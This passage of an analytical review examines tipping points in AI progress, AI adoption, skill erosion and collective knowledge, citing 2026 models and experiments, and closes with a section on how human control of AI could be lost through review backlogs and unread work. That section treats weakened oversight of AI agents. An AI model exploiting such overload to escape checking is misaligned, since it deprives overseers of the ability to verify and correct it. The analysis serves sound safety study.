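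In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say the least certain link is how greater capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data or computing power for experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The METR study led one group of forecasters to change their views sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, infers that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even using their most aggressive model, the forecasters had estimated less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that speed-up by November. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027,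 unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

### What the trends can tell apart

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability by how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, a single straight line predicted them poorly, which is good evidence that progress has sped up. A pair of straight lines fit best overall, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

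Several other curves fitted individual measures about equally well, but they have very different implications. A pair of lines represents a new method that raised the pace once, an exponential keeps accelerating, and a hyperbola reaches infinity on a particular date. Only three of the four measures accelerated. On the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. The three that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

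METR's study largely rules out faster growth in computing power as the cause at Anthropic, but it can't show whether R is above 1. In the steady-pace equation, the pace eventually doubles whether R is 0.5 or above 1, but with R = 0.5 it then stops rising. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow the pace over several generations of models while accounting for growth in staff and computing power. They may not be able to measure it well enough, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

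The forecasts don't distinguish between the models either. Lifland and colleagues' main model, which includes the feedback from automation, gives a median date of February 2027 for AI that replaces the best researchers when fitted to METR's estimate. A straight-line extrapolation with no further acceleration gives a date before the end of 2027, and an extrapolation of how much faster staff say they work gives mid-2028. The arrival of such an AI in 2027 would therefore not show that the feedback loop had passed a threshold, because progress at the recent pace could have been enough.

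A fold is harder still to detect. In the preprint's model without a ceiling, if F rises steadily from zero, X accelerates both before and after the fold. An accelerating curve is therefore compatible with a fold ahead, a fold already passed or no fold. Evidence of the pull that the model assumes would support a fold, such as capability falling back when a developer loses computing power or funding. None of these studies reports such a decline.

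## Could a population settle at either low or high use of AI?

The share of people who use AI for a task can fall as well as rise, while nothing obvious pulls AI capability back down, so the share of users is a more natural candidate for a fold. Economists have studied self-reinforcing adoption since the 1980s. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, examined products that become more useful to each person as more people use them. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, and a small reward would not persuade individual drivers to switch. In his model of two competing technologies, if people's own preferences are worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 1,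 everyone picks the leading technology once it is more than 10 adopters ahead. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that ownership and contracts can resolve many of the inefficiencies that network effects seem to cause.

A chatbot is useful even to someone whose colleagues don't have one, so its network effects may be weak. Several models from 2026 rely on a different feedback, in which people who use AI practise less, so their unaided skill declines and giving up AI becomes less attractive.

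### How lost practice can create two stable states

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, consider a population in which everyone does the same task, either unaided or with AI. The value of a person's work is

b_h·s when unaided, and b_a − c·x with AI

Here s is the person's unaided skill, x is the share of people using AI, and b_h and b_a are the benefits of the two ways of working. The term c·x represents crowding: AI makes people's work more alike, so AI-assisted work is worth less when many others use AI too. Skill follows

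ds/dt = ε(1 − s) when unaided, and ds/dt = ε(η − s) with AI

It therefore rises towards 1 with practice and declines towards a floor, η, without it. From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen other person and is more likely to copy them if their work is worth more. A few people also switch at random, at a rate m. The control parameter is b_a, the benefit of AI.

In the simplest version, unaided workers are only as skilled as the population average. In the long run that average is 1 − (1 − η)x, so the advantage of AI over unaided work is

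b_a − b_h + Γx, with Γ = b_h(1 − η) − c

If Γ is positive, this advantage grows as more people use AI, because the loss of skill outweighs the crowding. But random switching keeps mixing the population, so two stable states are possible only if

Γ > 8m

The 8 in the condition Γ > 8m comes from the balance between copying and random switching, which cancel when b_a = b_h − Γx − m/x + m/(1 − x). If the right side always rises with x, there is one equilibrium for each value of b_a. The slope of the right side is m/x² + m/(1 − x)² − Γ, and the first two terms are smallest at x = ½, where they add up to 8m. If Γ is larger than 8m, the slope is negative around x = ½, and there is a fold at each of the two points where the slope changes sign.

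Frigerio and colleagues' main example has b_h = 1, η = 0, c = 0.25 and m = 0.002, so Γ is 0.75, far above the minimum of 0.016. As the benefit of AI slowly increases, use rises gradually to about 5 per cent, then jumps to over 99 per cent when the benefit passes 0.925. It falls back only when the benefit drops below 0.325.

At a benefit of 0.6, AI use can settle at either about 0.5 per cent or about 99.4 per cent. In the high state, crowding reduces the value of AI-assisted work to 0.35, while almost everyone in the low state produces work worth nearly 1. People in the high state would be better off if they all returned to unaided work and relearned the skill, but anyone who switches back while others don't starts with work worth almost nothing.

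### Why individual skill narrows the loop

People who work without AI have usually been practising, so they are more skilled than average. When Frigerio and colleagues tracked each person's skill separately, the hysteresis loop became much narrower.

The size of the effect depends on ρ, the rate at which skill adapts divided by the rate at which people switch. If people switch often, everyone has a similar mixture of practice and disuse. If they switch rarely, unaided workers keep their skill however many others lose theirs. With η = 0, the average gap in skill between the two groups is ρ/(1 + ρ), and the feedback weakens to

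Γ = b_h(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c

At ρ = 1, the gap is half the skill scale and Γ is 0.25 instead of 0.75. The folds are at about 0.79 and 0.96, so the loop is less than a third as wide as before. Simulations of 4,000 people gave a similar loop. The loop closes when ρ reaches about 2.8, and use then responds to the benefit of AI without a jump.

People's habits could last long enough for a population to settle at either low or high use of AI. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted a half-life of about 48 days to published data on unused cognitive skills. If that figure is right and half the population uses AI, both outcomes become possible once people keep to one way of working for a little over a year on average.

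Persistent habits also have the drawback of splitting the population into people with high skill and people with low skill. If 40 per cent of people use AI and η = 0, average skill is 0.6 whatever the value of ρ. Most people have a skill near 0.6 when they switch often, but when they switch rarely, many are close to 1 and many others close to 0.

More varied AI output also reduces crowding, which opposes high use. With ρ = 1, reducing c from 0.25 to 0.10 lowers the return fold from 0.79 to 0.65 but hardly moves the upper fold, because crowding matters little while few people use AI. Variety would therefore do little to start a jump to high use, but it would make one harder to reverse.

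### What it takes to go back

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) uses a similar model to ask when a population that relies on AI would return to unaided work. The simplest version has no crowding or random switching, and an expert's work is worth 1. In this version, experts imitate a lone AI user only if the benefit of AI is above 1.

Returning to low use is harder because, once everyone has lost the skill, a person who gives up AI (a "holdout") starts with almost none. Their skill grows while they persist, but they may go back to AI at any time. Unaided work spreads if each holdout converts, on average, more than one other person before going back. Lambiotte proves that this happens when a holdout's skill, averaged over the attempt, exceeds the benefit of AI.

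Suppose relearning has a characteristic time of five weeks and holdouts give up after two weeks on average. If they give up at random, their average skill is 2/(2 + 5), or 0.29. The threshold in Lambiotte's model is slightly higher, at 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts give up soonest. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49.

How fast skill erodes does not affect this threshold, because long-term users have lost the whole skill either way. Lambiotte checked this by placing 20 unskilled holdouts among 10,000 unskilled AI users. The population was equally likely to return to low use at two erosion rates, one four times the other.

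Skill erosion matters earlier, because it moves the boundary between the basins of low and high use. At a benefit of 0.6, if skills have had time to adjust, the population moves to high use once use passes 71 per cent when skills erode slowly, or 48 per cent when they erode four times as fast.

Populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. For example, two populations might both have 70 per cent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6, with everyone either an expert or completely unskilled. In the first, all non-users and 43 per cent of users are experts. In the second, 20 per cent of non-users and 77 per cent of users are experts. According to the boundary that Lambiotte fitted to simulations at a benefit of 0.6, the first population returns to unaided work and the second ends with everyone using AI.

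The difference arises because people can see the quality of non-users' work and copy it. A user's remaining skill is hidden and keeps eroding, so it helps only if that person stops using AI. In this example, a non-user's skill has about three times as much influence on the outcome as the same amount of skill in a user. Average skill alone predicted 86 per cent of the simulated outcomes, and adding each group's average and spread raised this to 97 per cent. Surveys that report only the number of AI users and average skill could therefore leave out information needed to predict the outcome.

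### Random switching and temporary price cuts

Without random switching, zero use and full use are always equilibria, because nobody has anyone different to copy. An unstable equilibrium meets full use at a benefit of 0.32 and zero use at a benefit of 1. Each state loses its stability where the unstable equilibrium meets it, but remains an equilibrium. Both thresholds are therefore transcritical bifurcations, although the population still moves all the way from one state to the other.

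Random switching turns each threshold into a fold, as the small constant input did in the second section. If people choose at random in 1 of every 200 decisions, the folds are at 0.40 and 0.91. If they do so in 1 of every 50, the folds are at 0.48 and 0.82. A little random switching thus halves the range in which both states are stable.

Lambiotte then simulated a temporary boost to the benefit, such as a period of low prices. A population of 10,000 started with low use at a benefit of 0.6, where low and high use are both stable. The benefit rose to 1.2 for a set time and then returned to 0.6. Lambiotte ran 20 simulations for each duration.

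| Length of the boost | Runs still at high use long afterwards |
|---|---|
| 15 time units | None |
| 16 time units | 30 per cent |
| 17 time units | All |

One time unit is the average time between a person's decisions about whether to use AI. If people decide weekly, a price cut lasting about four months is enough to keep use high for at least the roughly eight years the simulation covers. This overshoot lasts too long for the old state to recover. The shortest cut that has this effect lasts 37 units at the slowest rate of skill erosion tested and 11 at the fastest.

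Rapid changes in the benefit also make the loop look wider than it is. When the benefit changed by 0.01 per time unit, use passed one half at a benefit of 1.11 on the way up and 0.19 on the way down, far outside the folds at 0.82 and 0.48. Real data from a period of fast AI progress could overstate the loop's width in the same way.

### When high use is the goal

Hospitals may have the opposite problem. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who can reject an AI tool, use it superficially or reorganise their work around it. For example, software that writes up consultations saves each doctor some time, but a clinic can see more patients only if doctors, administrators and the booking system all change how they work.

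Suppose that superficial use brings a doctor a net benefit of 2. Reorganising brings a net loss of 2 at first, but once enough colleagues have done it, the doctor also receives up to 8 as a share of the hospital's gains. Reorganising is therefore better for the doctor only if that share exceeds 4. Suppose also that superficial users contribute a fifth as much to effective adoption as doctors who reorganise, and that half the gains have appeared when effective adoption reaches 60 per cent. The tipping point is then at 50 per cent of doctors reorganising, and below it everyone drifts to superficial use.

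Both outcomes are stable, but neither disappears in a fold when the payoffs change, because under this copying rule it is always an equilibrium for every doctor to do the same thing. A hospital that counts users could easily miss the trap, since it would record full adoption.

Ercole adds two slower processes. First, reorganising gets easier while enough doctors have done it, and it never gets harder again. A trial that gets this many doctors to reorganise therefore makes the next attempt easier, even if the trial later collapses. Second, if the hospital keeps most of the gains, doctors lose trust and expect less from the next attempt. Repeated trials help only if reorganising gets easier quickly enough compared with the loss of trust.

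### A single user, and a contagion

Krakauer finds a similar loop for an individual user. A person's competence grows when they do steps of a task unaided and declines when the tool does them. They rely on the tool more when it is more available and when their competence is low. A competent user stays competent until availability passes 0.87 of its maximum, and a dependent user recovers only when availability falls below 0.38. At 0.6, competence can be 0.99 or 0.19, depending on whether the person learned the skill before using the tool.

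This result depends on how sharply people turn to the tool when their competence drops. Krakauer uses a steepness of 12, at which the temptation to use the tool rises from 10 to 90 per cent of its maximum as competence falls by about a third of the scale. If the steepness is 4 or less, his equations have only one equilibrium, however available the tool is. Krakauer accepts that the evidence for two stable states in real users is indirect.

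*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) treats the use of language models as a contagion, in which people move between not using them, using them and depending on them persistently. The fold, and so the sudden jump in use, depends on collective reinforcement, meaning that wider use makes each contact more persuasive. Contagion alone does not produce a fold, because in the standard epidemic model infections rise gradually past the threshold.

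A simple equation, which is not theirs, shows the difference:

dx/dt = βx(1 + qx)(1 − x) − x

Here β is the rate at which users persuade others, q is the strength of reinforcement, and the last term represents people who stop. With q = 0, use grows gradually from zero once β passes 1. With q = 3, use jumps to 67 per cent at β = 1 and collapses only when β falls below 0.75.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

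The benefit of AI matters most, because in the models of Frigerio and colleagues and of Lambiotte, a low-use state exists only while AI-assisted work is worth less than an expert's. Once AI-assisted work on a task is worth more, use becomes high regardless of how many people used AI before. Hysteresis then matters only if the benefit later falls, perhaps because prices rise or a service closes. In both models, the quality of AI doesn't depend on how many people use it, although in practice heavy use might improve later AI systems or fill their training data with AI-generated material.

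Both also assume that AI-assisted work is equally good whoever does it. If users need skill to direct the AI and catch its mistakes, losing that skill makes assisted work less valuable as well as unaided work. In the simplest version of Frigerio and colleagues' model, there are no longer two stable states if a loss of skill reduces the value of assisted work by about three quarters as much as it reduces the value of unaided work.

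Copying without foresight also widens the hysteresis loop. In Lambiotte's model, holdouts give up without considering how much skill they would soon regain. With a relearning time of five weeks, a person's skill would average 0.90 of an expert's over the first year back. Someone who planned a year ahead would return to working without AI whenever the benefit of AI was below 0.90, and most of the loop would vanish. If relearning took 50 weeks, the average would be only 0.38 and much of the loop would remain. Lambiotte also tested a rule, again without planning, under which people copy only those whose work is worth more. The range with two stable states narrowed from 0.24 to 0.20.

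However, Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that lock-in can become worse when people anticipate which technology others will choose.

Real jobs consist of many tasks, and AI is better at some than others. Each task could have its own folds, so total use might rise smoothly even if use for individual tasks jumped, as with the patches of vegetation in a lake. Total use could also rise smoothly because no task has a fold.

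In the models, everyone also observes everyone else, whereas people mostly copy colleagues and friends. Skilled people who work together without AI might encourage each other to continue, while the same number scattered among AI users would start using it. Depending on the network, low and high use could persist side by side, or one could spread steadily into the other with much less hysteresis.

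None of the population models has parameters fitted to data on AI use, so the values 0.925, 0.325, 0.48 and 0.82 only illustrate how the models behave. Frigerio and colleagues propose a check that needs only one survey. If their skill equation holds and use is steady, the skill gap between non-users and users should equal the variance of skill divided by (1 − η)x(1 − x). Passing this check would support their account of how skills change, but it would not show that a population has two stable states, because the formula also holds when there is only one.

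### Which interventions do the models favour?

| Model | Aim | Favoured interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Frigerio and colleagues | Prevent lock-in | Keep people practising while they use AI, and reward distinctive work |
| Lambiotte | Make a return possible | Train people who go back to unaided work |
| Ercole | Get doctors to reorganise | Guarantee their share of the gains by contract, then subsidise early adopters and move whole teams together |
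| Krakauer | Protect individual competence | Teach the skill before introducing the tool, and prefer tools whose workings people can learn |
| Solé and colleagues | Prevent dependence | Slow the spread of use and make it easier to stop |

Frigerio and colleagues seem to disagree with Lambiotte about tools that keep users engaged. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, such tools can remove the loop. At ρ = 1, this happens if long-term users keep about 47 per cent of full skill. Lambiotte expects engaging tools to leave the thresholds unchanged, so that the boost only needs to last longer to cause lock-in. Frigerio and colleagues assume that these tools raise the level at which skill stops falling, while Lambiotte assumes that skill still falls to zero, but more slowly. A developer who wanted to make high use reversible would therefore have to measure how much skill people keep after long use,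 as well as how quickly they lose it at first.

Practice and retraining would help people keep or regain skills even if use responded gradually, with no fold. The case for limiting a temporary price cut is weaker because it depends on both states being stable at the normal price. In Ercole's model, where the high state is desired, a temporary subsidy is part of the solution.

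## Does the evidence on lost skills and knowledge point to a threshold?

In the adoption models, people who rely on AI lose unaided skill, and this loss discourages them from going back to working without it. Several experiments support the assumption that skill is lost. But skill could decline gradually as use grows and recover along the same path as use falls, so a loss of skill is not in itself evidence of a threshold.

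### What experiments on skill have found

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some students had unrestricted access to GPT-4, some had a tutoring version that gave hints without direct answers, and a control group had no AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Unrestricted access raised performance during practice by about 48 per cent, but those students then scored 17 per cent below the control group on a closed-book exam. The tutoring version raised performance during practice even more, and its users did not score significantly below the control group on the exam.

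The tutor therefore preserved learning, as far as one exam can show. The students were still learning the material, so the 17 per cent deficit among those with unrestricted access may have arisen because they learned less of it, rather than because they lost a skill they already had.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI, before and after about three months in which they could use AI for other patients. The detection rate fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the decline.

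In randomised experiments with about 1,200 people, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that those who had used an AI assistant for around ten minutes then did worse without it and gave up more often. Because the effect appeared so quickly, it may reflect lower effort more than lost ability.

These experiments test for a loss at only one or two levels of assistance. A 17 per cent deficit at one level fits a gradual decline, a steep but reversible one, and a fold equally well. None of the experiments raises the benefit of AI in steps and then lowers it, and none follows people for long after the AI is gone. An essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues came slightly closer to testing recovery. It followed 54 adults over three sessions, and nine of those who had used a language model later wrote one essay without it. One session is far too short to show whether they would have regained their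 earlier level.

### A collapse at 85 per cent of human ability?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that human skill collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 0.85 of human capability. Their equations are

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

H is human skill, D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and K is the AI's capability, with 1 as the level of a fully skilled human. In the first equation, skill grows with practice and declines with delegation. In the second, people delegate more if the AI is better than they are, or if others already delegate a lot.

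Full delegation without skill is stable at every K. Full skill without delegation is also stable when K is below 1, and an unstable equilibrium then separates the two states. When K reaches 1, the unstable equilibrium meets the full-skill state, and the two exchange stability in a transcritical bifurcation. Above 1, the population moves to full dependence. Lowering K afterwards does not reverse this, because once everyone delegates everything, nothing in the second equation makes anyone start practising again.

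The figure of 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people with random variation in their skill and behaviour. Average skill after 200 steps was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. Park and colleagues define the threshold as the point where this curve is steepest, but a steep, reversible response also has such a point.

The paper attributes the gap between 0.85 and 1 to noise, which pushes some people over the basin boundary early. If so, the 0.85 figure depends on how long the simulation runs. It also depends partly on which basin the simulated population starts in. The simulations begin with skill near 0.8 and delegation near 10 per cent. With the paper's baseline rates and K = 0.85, a population that starts there reaches full dependence under the two equations even without noise. One that starts with skill of 0.95 and delegation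 of 2 per cent returns to full skill.

Their claim that dependence is practically irreversible also seems too strong. They state that if people stopped using AI altogether, skill would take about 2,000 time units to grow from zero to one half. Solving their equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. At their baseline forgetting rate, full delegation also takes about 92 time units to reduce skill from 0.8 to 0.05.

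### What the school scores can show

Park and colleagues support the model with two kinds of data. For each of four fields, they fit one forgetting rate to one observed decline. For the endoscopists, a 21 per cent decline over 12 weeks gives a rate of 0.02 per week. An equation with one adjustable number can reproduce any single observation, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that such a fit cannot test the model. The formula they use here is exponential decay, which has no threshold. For navigation, they interpret a correlation between satnav use and poorer spatial memory as a decline of about 30 per cent, although a correlation does not give the size of a decline.

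The second data set contains 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries, from international school tests held between 2003 and 2022. The model's first equation alone, with three adjustable numbers and each country's internet adoption in place of D, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. K does not appear in that equation, so the fit cannot locate a threshold in K. The equation also has just one stable level of skill for any fixed level of internet adoption, so the evidence does not test the part of the model that produces two stable states.

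The data also show no sudden drop. The average score in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell gradually from 500 to 472, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of the last year covered. The model fits this average better than a straight line does, but the two differ greatly only at levels of AI capability where there are no data. Changes in curricula, migration and the pandemic may also have affected the scores. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model.

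Their estimate that AI has already passed the threshold depends on treating exam results as K. They divide an AI model's score by an expert's and average the ratio over four tests, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. On the medical exam alone, GPT-4's ratio had already reached 1. An exam tests only part of what a doctor does, so these ratios do not show that doctors are past even the stricter threshold.

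*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a transcritical threshold and locates it at the steepest point of a curve. Its model links human thinking, data quality and AI capability. With the linear relations used in the simulation, however, the three equations have exactly one equilibrium for every level of reliance on AI above zero, and it is always stable. The outcome gets worse as reliance grows, but no bifurcation occurs.

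### When advice reduces shared knowledge

A community can also lose knowledge that no single member holds. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case. People who study a case learn about both, and what they learn about the disease adds a little to the community's shared knowledge. They ignore this benefit to others when they decide how hard to study. AI gives advice about the particular case, so people study less and add less to the shared knowledge. With less shared knowledge, further study is less worthwhile, because the details of a case are of little use without an understanding of the disease.

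Whether this feedback produces a fold depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which Acemoglu and colleagues measure as an elasticity with a critical value of 4. With an elasticity of 3, for example, a 1 per cent fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by about 3 per cent.

The number comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain knowledge with the effort people supply when knowledge is scarce. Knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and in the model the effort needed to replace it is proportional to the square of the stock of knowledge. The reward for effort is proportional to the stock's square root. If the stock falls to a quarter of its former level, the effort needed to keep it there falls to a sixteenth, and the reward falls to a half. With an elasticity of 3, people still supply an eighth of their former effort, which is more than enough, so knowledge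 recovers. With an elasticity of 5, they supply only a thirty-second, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

If the elasticity is below 4, the community has one stable level of knowledge above zero, which declines without a jump as AI advice becomes more accurate. If the elasticity is above 4, zero knowledge is also stable, and an unstable equilibrium lies between the two stable levels. More accurate advice then brings the upper two equilibria together until they vanish in a fold. Zero knowledge remains stable even if the AI becomes very inaccurate, so reducing its accuracy after a collapse does not by itself restore the community's knowledge.

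Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the policy that follows from this: a temporary moratorium on AI advice to rebuild the stock of knowledge, then a permanent cap on the accuracy of that advice. The moratorium can work only if the stock is still above the basin boundary that exists without AI.

The cap would also leave little room for error. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, in the limit of very large communities, the welfare-maximising accuracy is a fixed fraction of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. When the elasticity is above 4, that fraction exceeds 0.8, so the best accuracy is less than a fifth below the fold. Their calculation assumes that the regulator knows exactly where the fold is.

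### Which of these conditions has anyone measured?

Acemoglu and colleagues do not fit the model to data. In a July appraisal, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. They expect it to vary widely, since licensing, liability and reputation make doctors and engineers keep learning, while people who learn only to finish a task may stop as soon as AI can finish it for them. Stone Center likewise expects erosion without collapse where training is mandatory.

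Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring how effort responds to AI's accuracy. That would be useful, but the critical value of 4 applies to a different elasticity, which describes how effort responds to its reward. Researchers would also need to know how much a given gain in accuracy reduces that reward.

The value of 4 depends on the form of the equations. In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, knowledge decays by a fixed fraction each period, so the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the stock instead of its square. If the reward still follows the square root, the critical elasticity is 2.

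In the basic model, AI also adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption, and cite the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold as new knowledge that anyone can use. AI could also help people turn a private solution into a public explanation. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include AI-generated knowledge. If this knowledge replaces human learning only imperfectly, general knowledge can still collapse, but not to zero.

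The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to similar platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the idea that AI reduces contributions to shared knowledge, but people may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company sites. Such a decline would also occur whether the elasticity is above or below 4.

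### A fold at a machine capacity of 11.98

Jolakoski and colleagues find a fold in a model of individual ability. Its state variables are a person's reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge, both on a scale like that of IQ tests. Each supports the other, and without AI, reasoning ability settles at about 88 and knowledge at about 105. AI can strengthen or weaken these links, and its influence grows with the ratio of machine capability to human ability. If AI weakens the links and human ability declines, the ratio can rise even if AI doesn't improve, which weakens the links further.

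The control parameter is the part of machine capability that does not depend on human ability. When AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge strongly enough, a stable and an unstable equilibrium meet where this parameter equals 11.98. Jolakoski and colleagues solve directly for the point where the recovery rate is zero, and confirm that the rate falls roughly as the square root of the distance to that point, as expected near a fold.

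The data determine much less than this precision suggests. Jolakoski and colleagues choose the state without AI to match a typical pattern of ageing, and they set the starting level of machine capability from one benchmark. They vary the strength of AI's effects instead of estimating it. The fold at 11.98 occurs only if sufficiently capable AI would reverse the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, so that better reasoning would reduce knowledge. If AI could at most cancel this contribution, no fold would occur within the range they study. If AI's effects have the opposite sign, AI raises both reasoning and knowledge.

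The required strength also depends on how much of a person's knowledge is maintained by sources other than reasoning. The calibration puts this share at 13 per cent, which means AI's maximum effect must be at least 1.23 times the original contribution of reasoning. This minimum is 0.89 if the share is zero and 1.87 if it is 30 per cent. The ageing data fit all three shares equally well.

At the fold, reasoning has declined to 51 and knowledge to 33. Elsewhere in their analysis, Jolakoski and colleagues treat only scores from 40 to 140 as interpretable, so the fold lies outside that range. Beyond the fold, the model has no equilibrium with positive knowledge, so it has no second stable state and no hysteresis loop. At 2 units before the fold, the recovery time is already 28 years, so a person could spend most of a career far from equilibrium.

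### Tipping in social conventions

Experiments on conventions come closer to a controlled test of social tipping. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues had online groups of 20 to 30 people play a game in which pairs earned money by choosing the same name for a picture. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who all stuck to the same alternative. The old name survived when these people made up less than about a quarter of the group, but above that share most of the others switched.

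Ashery and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game with language models in place of people. The models settled on shared names without central coordination, and a committed minority could make the group switch to a different name. How large the minority had to be depended on the model and on which name was already in use.

Both experiments are good evidence that a social system can have a threshold, because the researchers controlled the size of the minority and could repeat the test in separate groups. But a name in this game has value only because others use it, which is not true of a chatbot. The experiments also measure how many committed people it takes to change a convention, not how much the benefit of a technology must change. The critical share of a quarter is therefore not an estimate of a threshold for AI use.

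### How to test for hysteresis in AI use

A direct test would combine separate groups, as in the conventions experiments, with the starting-state test that biologists used on bacteria. It could involve 100 teams of eight, or 800 people, slightly fewer than in the Turkish classrooms. They would do paid work that AI can also do, such as translation or bookkeeping, and be able to see how well their own teammates are doing. The teams should have no contact with each other, and the AI model should stay the same throughout.

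For the first four months, half the teams would work without AI and the other half would use it for everything. If unused skill has a half-life of 48 days, as Krakauer estimated, the second group would keep about 18 per cent of the skill it could lose. Every team could then choose when to use AI, but would pay a fee for each task done with it. The fee sets the net benefit of AI, which is the control parameter. The researchers would assign 20 teams to each of five fees, ten from each group, and hold each fee constant for at least eight months.

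If there are two stable states, teams with different histories should keep different skill levels at the middle fees and reach similar levels at the highest and lowest fees. The researchers would have to run the experiment until any gap between the teams stopped shrinking. They should also give everyone short tests without AI, because they can't otherwise measure the skill of people who use AI every day. The tests must be rare enough that they don't serve as practice.

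The researchers would next raise the fee in small steps and lower it again to find the thresholds. They would do this at two different speeds to rule out a loop caused only by delay.

Some additional teams should have to work without AI one day a week. If lost practice sustains high use, the day without AI should narrow the range of fees at which a team's use depends on its history, just as weakening the feedback removed the jump in the bacteria. If the range stayed the same, something else would be sustaining high use, such as habit or the example of colleagues.

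Companies could provide less controlled evidence. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times. Such rollouts show only how people respond as AI becomes available, so researchers would also need to measure unaided skill before and after a company withdraws the assistant or raises its price.

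## Could human control of AI be lost at a threshold and be hard to regain?

People control an AI system to the extent that they can check what it does, correct it and stop it. That takes time, expertise and the ability to manage without the system for a while, and heavy use of AI can reduce all of these. A backlog of unchecked work slows the people who check it. Experts who no longer do a task themselves get worse at judging it. An organisation that has handed over much of its work finds it increasingly hard to switch the AI off. These effects can produce a fold only if losing some control causes further loss, strongly enough to outweigh whatever restores control.

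### A review team that slows down when it falls behind

Overload is the easiest of these feedbacks to put into an equation. The example below is an illustration, not a finding. A team reviews work produced by AI, which arrives at a rate a, and the backlog B follows

dB/dt = a − cB/(1 + B²)

The last term is the rate at which the team clears work. It rises with the backlog up to B = 1, because the reviewers are less often idle, and then falls, because they lose time to reminders, interruptions and switching between items. Suppose the highest rate, c/2, is 100 items a week and B = 1 stands for 100 items.

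At a = 0.4c, or 80 items a week, the backlog has a stable equilibrium at 0.5 (50 items) and an unstable one at 2 (200 items). The two meet at a fold when a reaches 0.5c, or 100 items a week. Above that rate there is no equilibrium, and the backlog keeps growing.

Suppose arrivals are steady at 80 a week and a surge lifts the backlog to B = 4, or 400 items. The team then clears only about 0.235c, or 47 items a week, so the backlog shrinks only if arrivals fall below 47. If the manager cuts them to 40, it takes about 12 weeks to bring the backlog below 200, after which the team can keep up with 80 arrivals a week again. If the manager does nothing for nine weeks, the backlog doubles to 800, and arrivals must then fall below 25 a week for it to shrink.

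This equation has no second stable state, since a backlog that passes the threshold grows forever. In practice, people stop waiting and let some items through unread. If 4 per cent of the backlog goes through this way each week and 80 new items arrive, the backlog can settle at either 48 or about 1,700 items. At the higher level, the team checks about 12 items a week and the other 68 go through unread. The low-backlog state disappears when arrivals exceed 104 a week, but the high-backlog state disappears only when they fall below 56.

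The fold depends on reviewers getting less done as the backlog grows. If their rate levelled off instead, as in cB/(1 + B), any surge would clear by itself as long as arrivals stayed below c. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality past a threshold, when AI agents produce decisions much faster than people can verify them. But it gives no reason why the human rate should fall as the backlog grows, so slowing the agents should restore real review.

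*The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (2015) studies a queue where crowding slows the service and some customers give up. It finds that the queue has two states that it tends to settle near if the slowed staff can't keep up with arrivals. Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov, in *Service systems with slowdowns*, find that a queue can still perform well if congestion slows the service only a little.

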